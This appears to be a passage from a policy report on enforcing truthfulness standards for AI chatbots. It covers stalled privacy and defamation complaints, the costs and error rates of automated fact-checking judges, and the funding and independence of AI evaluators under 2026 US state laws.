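But enforcement is slow. Austria's regulator first tried to settle Schrems' complaint, then decided after four months that the case was not for Austria alone. In January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists the case as still pending 19 months after filing. Another person complained in October 2023 about access to personal data, including data used to train OpenAI's models. That complaint took six months to reach Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which published its decision more than two years after that. The commission's workload is also growing. Complaints rose 45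 percent in 2025, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2025* (2026).

In a more serious case, ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had murdered two of his children. In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf, seeking to have OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model. The Irish regulator now leads this case as well, and noyb lists it as pending after more than 18 months.

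| Complaint | Begun | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Walters against OpenAI | 2023 | Lost in May 2025 |
| Wolf River against Google | March 2025 | Apparently no ruling on the merits |
| Starbuck against Google | October 2025 | May proceed, as of July 2026 |
| Munich publishers against Google | 2026 | Temporary injunction, with an appeal planned |
| Schrems against OpenAI | April 2024 | Pending after 19 months |
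| Holmen against OpenAI | March 2025 | Pending after more than 18 months |

Penalties may not last either. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that the court decided almost entirely on the procedural question of which regulator had jurisdiction, so the ruling settled little about ChatGPT itself.

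An AI system may be obsolete by the time a regulator rules on it. In May 2026 four Canadian regulators, including the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy laws (PPC Land, *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start*, 2026). They had examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, but they consider the findings relevant to later products.

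### Falsehoods about nobody in particular

Neither kind of law covers the wrong ballot deadline in Pennsylvania. It damages nobody's reputation and contains no personal data, even though it could cause thousands of people to lose their votes. Nor do these laws cover most false claims about crime rates, taxes or vaccines. If a chatbot invented a war medal for a candidate, the candidate would have no reason to sue for defamation. A European candidate could in theory complain about inaccurate personal data, but probably wouldn't want to.

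An adjudicator of the kind Evans and colleagues propose could take all these complaints, because it judges the statement and doesn't need a victim. Somebody still has to notice the falsehood, and a voter who trusts a wrong deadline may notice only after missing the real one. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest searching perhaps the first few hundred conversations after a system's release, if the users consent. This would catch common errors but would miss many rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a particular falsehood, a search of 300 has a 74 percent chance of missing it.

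### Keeping the evidence without keeping everything

An adjudicator needs a reliable record of the conversation. The Decoder could not reproduce the claim about Holmen with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noted that without the full chat history nobody could tell whether his earlier prompts had influenced the answer. Records can also protect developers. Google responded to Starbuck's suit by saying that a creative user can get a chatbot to say something misleading, and a full record would show whether anyone had done so.

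But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an archive of every conversation would attract hackers and governments. One compromise is for the company to attach a cryptographic signature to the conversation and leave the record with the user, who would hand it over only when making a complaint. The signature would have to cover the whole conversation, because otherwise a user could remove the message in which she asked the chatbot to make something up.

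This would work for the voter with the wrong deadline but not for Starbuck. He would need the records of strangers who asked about him, and his lawyer has acknowledged that it may be hard to identify even the two people who approached him about the claims. Only Google could search all its users' conversations for his name, and only if it had kept them. It could remove the users' names before giving the results to an adjudicator, but the questions people ask often reveal who they are.

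The user's copy of a conversation should usually be enough for falsehoods about voting rules or public policy, since anyone who receives such a falsehood can complain. The case for making companies store every conversation therefore rests mainly on falsehoods about individuals. Even for these, a short storage period might be enough, because a person who discovers a false claim can ask the company to preserve the relevant conversations from then on.

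## What checking an AI system costs compared with checking people

Evans and colleagues think society can demand more truthfulness from AI systems than from people, partly because a high standard should be less expensive and less intrusive to enforce. An evaluator can test a chatbot before it speaks to anyone, record its statements without spying on a person, and have software grade them. It can also avoid the expense of determining whether a falsehood did harm. And a rule that stops a chatbot from saying something takes away less freedom than one that stops a person.

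### How well the argument holds up

Testing in advance probably saves the most, because one test covers all the system's later conversations. If a test costs $250,000 and a chatbot answers 100 million questions before its next update, the test adds a quarter of a cent to the cost of each answer. An equally thorough test of a salesperson would cover only that salesperson. The saving shrinks if the chatbot adapts its answers to each user, because the test then covers less of what people hear.

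The case for recording is weaker. Logging everything a salesperson says would mean constant surveillance, which most people would reject. A chatbot has no private life to protect, but its logs also include what users say, so recording it still raises a privacy problem for them.

Software that can check a chatbot's claim about burglaries can check a mayor's just as cheaply, so automated grading isn't really an advantage of machines over people. The chatbot is easier to check because its words are already text and an evaluator can ask it the same question twenty times.

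Checking whether a claim is true seems much easier than proving that it caused harm. In the Walters case, a journalist disproved ChatGPT's claim the same day, but the lawsuit took about two years. The same gap exists for human speech. Lawmakers could punish people for falsehoods that harm nobody, but they mostly choose not to because people value the freedom to be wrong. Saving effort by checking chatbots only for truth therefore depends on treating a chatbot's freedom as less important than a person's.

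Evans and colleagues also expect AI systems to break the rules less often than people would, which would save money on penalties and appeals. They point out that scientists and lawyers still make mistakes in court after years of training, whereas AI often ends up outperforming experts. AI hasn't yet done so reliably on truthfulness. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which, in October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI hallucinated at rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent when summarising documents they had been given. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did better than all four. Violations this common would make enforcement expensive, even if an evaluator could detect them cheaply.

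### The price of a check

For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues paid a professional annotation company to check the claims in chatbots' answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three annotators judged each claim, at a total cost of about $7.50 per claim. The average answer contained 11.3 claims, so checking a whole answer cost about $85. Software had already found up to ten web pages for each claim, so a newsroom fact-check with interviews and an editor probably costs much more.

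The annotators found no conclusive evidence for or against 29 percent of the claims, and another 9 percent were opinions or otherwise impossible to check. The average cost per settled claim was therefore about $12.

Automated checking costs cents. SAFE, an early method from 2024, splits an answer into claims and runs several Google searches on each. Its developers reported that it was about 20 times cheaper than human annotators. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cheaper method, BAFE, which consults Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The paper compared three methods on 786 facts from AI-written biographies.

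| Method | Cost per answer | Time per answer | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | $0.02 | 40 seconds | 70% |
| BAFE | $0.07 | 7 minutes | 89% |
| SAFE | $0.49 | 29 minutes | 84% |

A human check costs $85, about 170 times as much as SAFE and nearly 1,300 times as much as BAFE. These ratios are rough, because biographies are easier to check than rumours and Zhao and colleagues were testing their own method. Still, a fairer comparison is unlikely to eliminate a gap this large.

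Much of the remaining cost comes from looking things up. *VeriScore*, another automated method, finds 23 claims in a typical answer of 14 sentences. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), it then needs 23 Google searches and 37 calls to AI models, which take about 100 seconds. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent check fake news articles written by other models. Each check cost more than 20 cents, about two-thirds of it for web search, while the cheapest models could write an article for about a tenth of a cent. Grading without a search can be very cheap. AI models labelled the claims for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, in 13,000 requests that cost about $50, or 0.4 cents each.

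Automated checking is therefore cheap compared with human checking, but not compared with producing the text. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluating every statement an AI system makes may one day be affordable. At BAFE's price, checking 100 million answers would cost about $7 million. Checking a sample would cost much less and is probably good enough for most purposes.

### How often automated judges are right

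The accuracy of an automated judge depends heavily on the task. The studies below measured accuracy in different ways, so small differences between their results mean little.

| What the judge had to decide | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer to a benchmark question about a document was correct | *DocScope* (2026) | Above 96% |
| Whether a claim in an AI search answer was supported | *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) | 90% to 95% |
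| Whether a fact in a biography was true | Zhao and colleagues | 89% |
| Whether a document supported a claim | Hobbs and Hinson | About 79.5% |
| Whether a web page supported or refuted a claim, or did neither | Niwa and colleagues | 74% to 75% |

The 79.5 percent figure is roughly the best average score on a public leaderboard with 11 sets of claims. The score gives equal weight to a judge's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. Scores on individual sets ranged from about 60 to 90 percent. Hobbs and Hinson sell one of the top systems, but a rival product scored almost the same.

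The lowest figures in the table are for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, which were given the relevant web page. Both did worse on the claims that mattered most. If somebody asks whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, the main claim is the yes or no answer, and a remark about hospital fees is a side detail. Sonnet 5 judged 77 percent of side details correctly but only 67 percent of main claims. GPT-5.1's gap was smaller, at 75 against 71 percent, and could be due to chance. An evaluator that reported only its judge's overall accuracy would hide this weakness.

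Cheap AI judges can also accept too many claims as supported. Niwa and colleagues tested four small Japanese models, and all of them performed worse when given the question and the full answer along with the claim. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labeled 54 percent of claims as supported when given each claim with the relevant passage. With the question and answer added, it labeled 93 percent as supported, even though its instructions were to judge only the claim.

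Some apparent errors are disagreements about how strict to be. In the study of AI search, two human annotators agreed on 88 percent of claims, so a judge that matches one of them 90 percent of the time does about as well as a second person would. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. An evaluator could therefore raise or lower every chatbot's reported error rate by choosing a different judge.

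### Why cheap grading can mislead

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, each containing one claim, and 2 percent of the answers are false. An automated judge catches 90 percent of the false answers and clears 95 percent of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| True answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

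The judge flags 6.7 percent of the answers as false, but only 2 percent are false. True answers outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on the true ones produces most of the flags, and only 27 percent of the flags are right. A newspaper that reported 6.7 percent as the chatbot's error rate would overstate it more than threefold, even though the judge is right about 95 percent of the time.

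Real judges can be worse than this. Two low-cost judges tested by Hobbs and Hinson accepted about 89 percent of supported claims and caught about 67 percent of unsupported ones. If 2 percent of answers were false, judges with these error rates would flag 12 percent of answers, and only 11 percent of the flagged answers would be false. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had people review an automated judge's labels. The reviewers confirmed 97 percent of the "supported" labels but only 65 percent of the "unsupported" ones. The judge was grading small models that make many errors. If it graded a more truthful chatbot, an even higher share of its flags would probably be false alarms.

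The flags are still useful for finding falsehoods. A human who checked answers at random would need about 50 checks to find one falsehood, which would cost $375 at $7.50 per check. Checking only the flagged answers would take fewer than four checks and cost about $28, but it would miss the tenth of falsehoods that the judge doesn't flag.

### Recovering the true rate

An evaluator can work back from the share of flagged answers to the true rate if it knows how often the judge errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that was designed for imperfect medical tests:

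true rate = (flagged + cleared − 1) / (caught + cleared − 1)

Here "flagged" is the share of all answers that the judge flags, "caught" is the share of false answers it catches, and "cleared" is the share of true answers it clears. In the example, this gives

(0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02

which is the correct 2 percent. The formula corrects the total but can't show which of the 670 flags are right.

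The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have already checked, and small mistakes in those estimates change the result a lot. Suppose the evaluator thinks the judge clears 95 percent of true answers. If it really clears 94 percent, the formula gives a rate of 3.2 percent instead of 2, and if it really clears 97 percent, the formula gives a negative rate.

The evaluator can use its human checkers to measure the judge or to measure the chatbot directly. Suppose it can afford 1,000 human checks and an unlimited number of automated ones, which cost almost nothing. If people check 1,000 random answers and the evaluator ignores the judge, the margin of error on the 2 percent is about 0.9 percentage points either way. If the evaluator instead uses the 1,000 checks to estimate the judge's error rates and then applies the formula, the margin is about 1.6 points,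 so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

The AI judge would start to help if it marked nearly 99 percent of true answers as true. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and none was good enough to improve on human checking alone. On an easier set of comparisons, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. A different method, PPI++, starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it. In the example, this would reduce the margin of error from 0.9 to about 0.8 points, a modest gain for a technology that makes grading hundreds of times cheaper.

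Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every chatbot can give wrong results. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) rates judges by the bottom half of the formula, caught + cleared − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When grading answers to biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one of his comparisons, reusing a judge's error rates ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence.

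Researchers are tempted to save work by estimating error rates from a small sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, using error rates estimated from 164 pairs. The paper acknowledges that those rates haven't been tested on pairs written entirely by humans. A certifier whose verdict could keep a product off the market would need better evidence for its error rates.

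### Costs the argument leaves out

The 2021 argument is based on comparing the cost of single checks, but an evaluator has to keep checking. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because the system changes. A new version may make different kinds of mistakes, so the evaluator should also measure its judge's accuracy again. For one chatbot in one language, 1,000 human checks at $7.50 each cost $7,500, and repeating them every month costs $90,000 a year.

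Testing an AI system in a new language requires a list of trusted websites in that language as well as translated questions. Niwa and colleagues compiled a list of 1,397 trusted Japanese websites, including those of ministries, newspapers and listed companies, and an evaluator in Brazil would have to compile its own. The answers to 46 percent of their questions could change over time, for example when a company changed its policy, so somebody has to keep the correct answers up to date.

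Long conversations are harder to grade than single answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the types of failure in AI agents that handled transactions over several turns. In one batch it flagged nothing. The formula doesn't help in that case, because the system may have made no errors or the judge may have missed them, and only human checks can show which.

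Deep audits also require people to handle secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material at the company under strict confidentiality agreements. Automated grading does little to reduce the cost of this work. Brundage and colleagues call for research to make the two most thorough levels of audit affordable as well as technically possible.

All these costs depend little on a developer's size, so they weigh more on small developers. Having people check 3,000 answers at $85 each would cost about $250,000, which is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion but a quarter for one that takes in $1 million. The small developer might also have adapted somebody else's model for several customers, and each version could need its own test.

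Evans and colleagues accept that truthfulness standards could make some uses of AI too expensive. They would base the standard on what AI can do at the time, so that most uses remain affordable, and they think it is right to price out uses where falsehoods would be especially harmful. But a lower standard doesn't help a small company much if the main expense is proving that it meets the standard. Exempting systems with few users would help more, though it could also exempt a local campaign's chatbot just before an election.

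They also argue that checking an AI system should be compared with having no standard, which would leave users to verify every important statement themselves. This argument works well for a chatbot with millions of users, who would otherwise repeat the same checks, but it is much weaker for a specialised system with a few hundred expert users who already check its answers.

### Where the advantage holds

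AI systems are much cheaper to check than people when many users ask the same question and the answer is on record. For example, paying people to look up the deadline for mail-in ballot requests in all 50 US states would cost $375, at $7.50 per state. An automated judge could then compare 10,000 chatbot answers with that list for about $40, at the price per request paid for *MUCH*. Having people check all 10,000 answers from scratch would cost $75,000. The evaluator can use the same list for every chatbot, so small developers don't have to pay to make their own. Campaign workers who give voters a wrong deadline on the doorstep can't be checked this way, because they leave no text to compare with the list.

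The cost advantage is smaller for claims that need fresh research, such as those about new rumours or local crime figures. Automated judges can flag suspicious answers cheaply, but people still have to check them. Checking for falsehoods about private individuals costs even more, because each person requires a separate investigation whose result is useful in few other conversations.

The cost advantage of checking an AI system mostly disappears for contested political claims. An evaluator can only measure an automated judge's errors against human verdicts, and people disagree about these claims. The fairness of the judge's verdicts depends on the people who wrote its instructions and checked its work, and their time costs as much as it would if a human had made the claims.

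## Who runs and pays for the evaluators

AI companies could hire and pay the people who evaluate their systems. Alternatively, a government could set up a public body or license private verifiers, or non-profits and universities could go on testing chatbots on their own initiative.

| | Who appoints the evaluators | Who pays | Access | Powers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry self-regulation | The company under test | The company | Whatever the company offers | Only what the company has promised | The company narrows the tests or drops the promise |
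| Government body | Ministers or officials | Taxpayers | Voluntary, unless a law compels it | From none to blocking a product | Ministers change the remit |
| Licensed private verifiers | The company, from a list of licence holders | Usually the company | Set by law or contract | Granting or refusing a certificate | Verifiers win clients by being lenient |
| Non-profits and universities | The evaluators themselves | Donors and grants, sometimes AI companies | The same as any user's, plus favours | Publicity | Companies ignore them or withdraw the favours |

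### Companies that supervise themselves

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders mostly evaluate leading AI models when the developer invites or hires them. The developer largely controls what they test, what they see and what they may publish. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would gain from the compulsory funding they propose. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom also work for evaluators, similarly describe one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

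In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over publishing the findings. Anthropic has promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", but that doesn't settle who decides how much is enough. An embedded evaluator could in principle find out whether training rewarded a chatbot for convenient falsehoods, which evaluators without inside access can't do. However, the companies made these pledges in response to worries about safety and can withdraw them.

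On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so nobody could sue a company for ignoring its auditor. It addresses the control of very powerful AI, not the truth of what chatbots tell voters.

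Self-regulation can be sturdier than this. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's decisions about their posts, is probably the nearest existing model for an industry-funded adjudicator. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement, so Meta can't easily punish a member for an unwelcome ruling. But the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust, so this arrangement protects individual rulings better than it protects the board itself.

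Companies can also capture evaluation by influencing what it covers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress. The bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that could kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that gave every voter in the country the wrong ballot deadline would fall far short of that threshold.

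Few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems, and many of them share friends, former employers and ideas about risk with staff at the AI companies. Evaluators who agree with a company about which dangers matter are unlikely to spend much time testing for others, even if nobody bribes them.

### A government body without a statute

British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test leading models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They did both without legislation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts two changes of mandate in those 15 months, as the institute moved from AI safety in general towards national security. Bias, discrimination and wider harms to society fell outside its scope.

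Those are the subjects closest to truthfulness. If the institute had been testing what chatbots tell people about immigration, ministers could have ended that work in the same way, without a vote in Parliament. If a statute protected the work, a parliamentary majority could still amend it, but ministers would have to argue for the change in public and might lose.

The institute also has no power to demand a model from a company, order changes to one or stop its release, and if a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament. Rost therefore rates external correction of AI systems under this arrangement as "failing", though the ratings are one author's judgement. He is less critical of the institute's accountability, because it publishes evaluation reports and answers questions from a parliamentary committee. It has also released its testing software, Inspect, publicly, so some of its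 work would survive if ministers closed the institute.

A proposed law would make evaluation compulsory, but the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. For now, the institute relies on the companies' willingness to cooperate, though not on their money.

### Private verifiers under licence

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that the government decide what results it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Clark was working at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their scheme, AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

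A government might require that fewer than one in 1,000 of an AI system's answers about voting contain a negligent falsehood, and let private verifiers work out how to test for that. These firms could pay specialists more than a ministry can and change their methods faster.

A government that licenses verifiers has to notice when one is too lenient. It must therefore measure the error rate itself, at least occasionally, which requires its own way of deciding which statements are false. Under licensing, the government doesn't make routine verdicts, but it still has the final say on what is true, a power that political interests would want.

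Some companies might welcome verification even if no law required it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to a "market for lemons", George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. A company that spends heavily on making its chatbot reliable can't charge more if a careless rival makes the same claims. Even professional investors struggle to tell the difference. In a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, 73 percent thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

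A certificate would help if buyers knew it was hard to earn. But if they can't tell strict certifiers from lenient ones, the market for certificates has the same problem, and strict certifiers lose business.

### Non-profits and universities

Non-profits such as Full Fact choose their own questions and publish what they find. They can't make a company respond, and they may depend on companies in less obvious ways.

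In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, money and model access it needed were at most partially independent. The same division of labour appeared in an international exercise in 2025, where Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running the models.

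Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for as long as the grant lasts. They treat free credits from an AI company as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them. This difference matters for field audits, which need a lot of answers. If a university group runs an audit on credits donated by the developers, a harsh report could end the project, and the group may soften its wording without being asked.

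Company money doesn't always have this effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Kalkar and colleagues note that separate committees oversee and review its research independently of both sponsors. A university that studied chatbots could copy this arrangement.

### How payment by the audited company bends results

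Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, and investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by very risky mortgages.

An evaluator of chatbots would have the same incentive. Suppose it earns $200,000 a year from one developer and thinks there is a 50 percent chance the developer would leave after a harsh report. A harsh report would then cost it an average of $100,000 a year. If a soft report carries a 2 percent risk of a scandal that would cost the evaluator $2 million, the expected cost is only $40,000. A rule that payment must not depend on the result barely changes this calculation, because the evaluator still wants next year's contract even though this year's fee is fixed.

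Results can be biased even if every evaluator is honest. The error rates that private auditors report for chatbots' answers about elections vary widely, probably in part because the auditors use different methods. A developer that could choose its auditor would naturally choose one whose method produced low error rates. This is a bigger problem for truthfulness than for a measurement on which all competent evaluators agree, because there are more defensible ways to measure truthfulness.

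The best evidence that a different payment system helps comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many of them to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left 240 factories under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one with three changes:

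- A lottery decided which auditor went to which factory.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- A second team repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on an index of several pollutants, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

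The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The second team could also measure the same chimney again and compare the readings, a check that evaluators of truthfulness often lack. Still, the experiment suggests that many auditors who skew their results do so because of who hires them, and that the companies they audit will behave better once the reports are honest.

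### The American laws of 2026

In 2026 several US states passed laws on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies, licensed or recognised by a state, that check AI systems. The laws are aimed at safety, and none requires testing whether a chatbot's statements are true.

| Law | Status | Must developers hire a verifier? | Subject of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No | Risks from AI systems |
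| California AB 1405 | In law since 9 September 2026 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Depends on the audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Signed 8 April 2026 | No, it only orders a study | Preventing injury and property damage |
| Illinois SB 315 | In law since July 2026 | Yes, if they are large frontier developers, from 2028 | Compliance with the law, which concerns catastrophic risks |

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising verifiers. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company being assessed may pay the verifier market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The main incentive to hire a verifier is that a court can consider the audit if somebody sues the company over harm done by its AI, though the audit doesn't decide the case. The law doesn't define "risks", so an organisation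 that tests truthfulness could argue that they include falsehoods.

Much depends on the criteria the agency chooses. The law requires it to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, and rivals may watch each other, but they also share an interest in criteria that are easy to meet. The California State Assembly's *SB 813* analysis describes an earlier version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law has no such body. The law gives advocates of private verification much of what they wanted, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists one of them, the group Fathom, as the bill's source.

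AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version extended this ban to 12 months after the audit, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version apparently lets auditors apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, unless the law's general ban on conflicts of interest prevents it. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that registration under a 2025 version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

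The AB 1405 register covers only certain audits. SB 813 defines these audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, the private groups that audit chatbots' election answers won't have to register.

Virginia's bill would originally have had a state agency license verifiers, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The final act, in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead asks a commission to study whether such a scheme is feasible. The study has a budget of $25,000, according to Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Fathom (2026) nevertheless called the legislation a landmark. The study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, not harms such as a voter missing a deadline.

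Only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must retain one every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor needs expertise in the safety of such models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also has detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the report. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill before it became law. That version required the developer to give the auditor the material it reasonably needs, and banned payment by results and any other financial tie between developer and auditor.

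These rules are useful, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. None of these accounts of the law mentions a lottery or a central fund.

Other schemes leave slightly more room for truthfulness. Connecticut is starting a pilot in which up to five verifiers will check AI systems against standards the state sets. A bill in Ohio would let licensed verifiers choose which risks to assess. The two congressional proposals that Kalkar and colleagues list, however, are about catastrophic risks.

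### Which proposals would work for truthfulness

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The United States already finances its overseer of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), through compulsory fees.

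This would suit truthfulness as well as safety, because evaluators have the same incentive to please a client whatever they measure. Kalkar and colleagues would have a committee choose among qualified bidders by competition or rotation, but a lottery among those bidders seems safer, because evaluators of truthfulness differ so much in strictness that whoever chooses the evaluator can often predict the verdict.

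Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators list the information they need access to before they start, and that an arbitrator make binding decisions when a company objects. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. Truthfulness evaluators need these rules less often than safety evaluators do, because they can learn a lot by questioning a chatbot as ordinary users. They would still need the rules to examine the chatbot's training and instructions, or to find out whether the developer had swapped the model.

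*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts convened at the request of California's governor, recommends safe harbours, which protect outside evaluators from legal action, and protection for whistleblowers. It presents both as ways to learn more than companies choose to disclose. Field auditors need such protection because many companies could use their terms of service against them. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established best practices. In audits of truthfulness, those practices should cover conduct, such as keeping records and letting the company reply. If they included an approved way of deciding what is true, an auditor who reached an unpopular verdict could lose protection.

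**Conflicts of interest.** Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company they are testing, or whose close relatives do. They would also bar verifiers from selling the company advice on how to fix the problems they find. Brundage and colleagues add cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These rules would work for truthfulness, but they deal only with money and careers. An evaluator's party loyalties may matter a great deal when she judges a model's claims about voter fraud, though they hardly matter when she tests whether it can help to build a weapon. Kalkar and colleagues leave open how to detect or manage political conflicts.

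Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with the power to withdraw accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues suggest reviewing a random sample of each verifier's work and adding test cases to its routine work without telling staff which ones they are. For clear facts such as ballot deadlines, these checks would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat, because the overseer knows the right answer.

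Borderline claims are harder because two honest evaluators will often disagree about them. A single disagreement proves nothing, but the overseer can check whether the disagreements mostly go one way. Suppose an evaluator and its checkers disagree about 100 claims made by one company's chatbot. If they are equally strict, the evaluator should be the more lenient one about 50 times, and the chance that it is more lenient at least 65 times is below 0.2 percent. The evaluator might be lenient with everybody, so the overseer should make the same count for other companies' chatbots. If the evaluator is lenient only with the company that pays it, the overseer has good reason to investigate.

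## How political interests can take control of an evaluator

An evaluator becomes worth controlling once people trust the systems it has approved. Evans and colleagues point out that many powerful actors dislike certain true statements, especially when other people believe them. A governing party may want to keep a scandal quiet, and a company may not want customers to know how much it pollutes. At present either can dismiss a chatbot's claim as a hallucination, and they will often be right. That excuse is much weaker if the chatbot has been certified and has a good record.

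Some people may want influence over the evaluator because a strict standard would stop chatbots from flatly stating something they sincerely believe, such as that God exists. Established companies may lobby to keep an expensive standard because it keeps competitors out. Evans and colleagues also expect some powerful actors to accept limits on their own chatbots in exchange for limits on their opponents' chatbots, which gives those actors a strong interest in who applies the limits.

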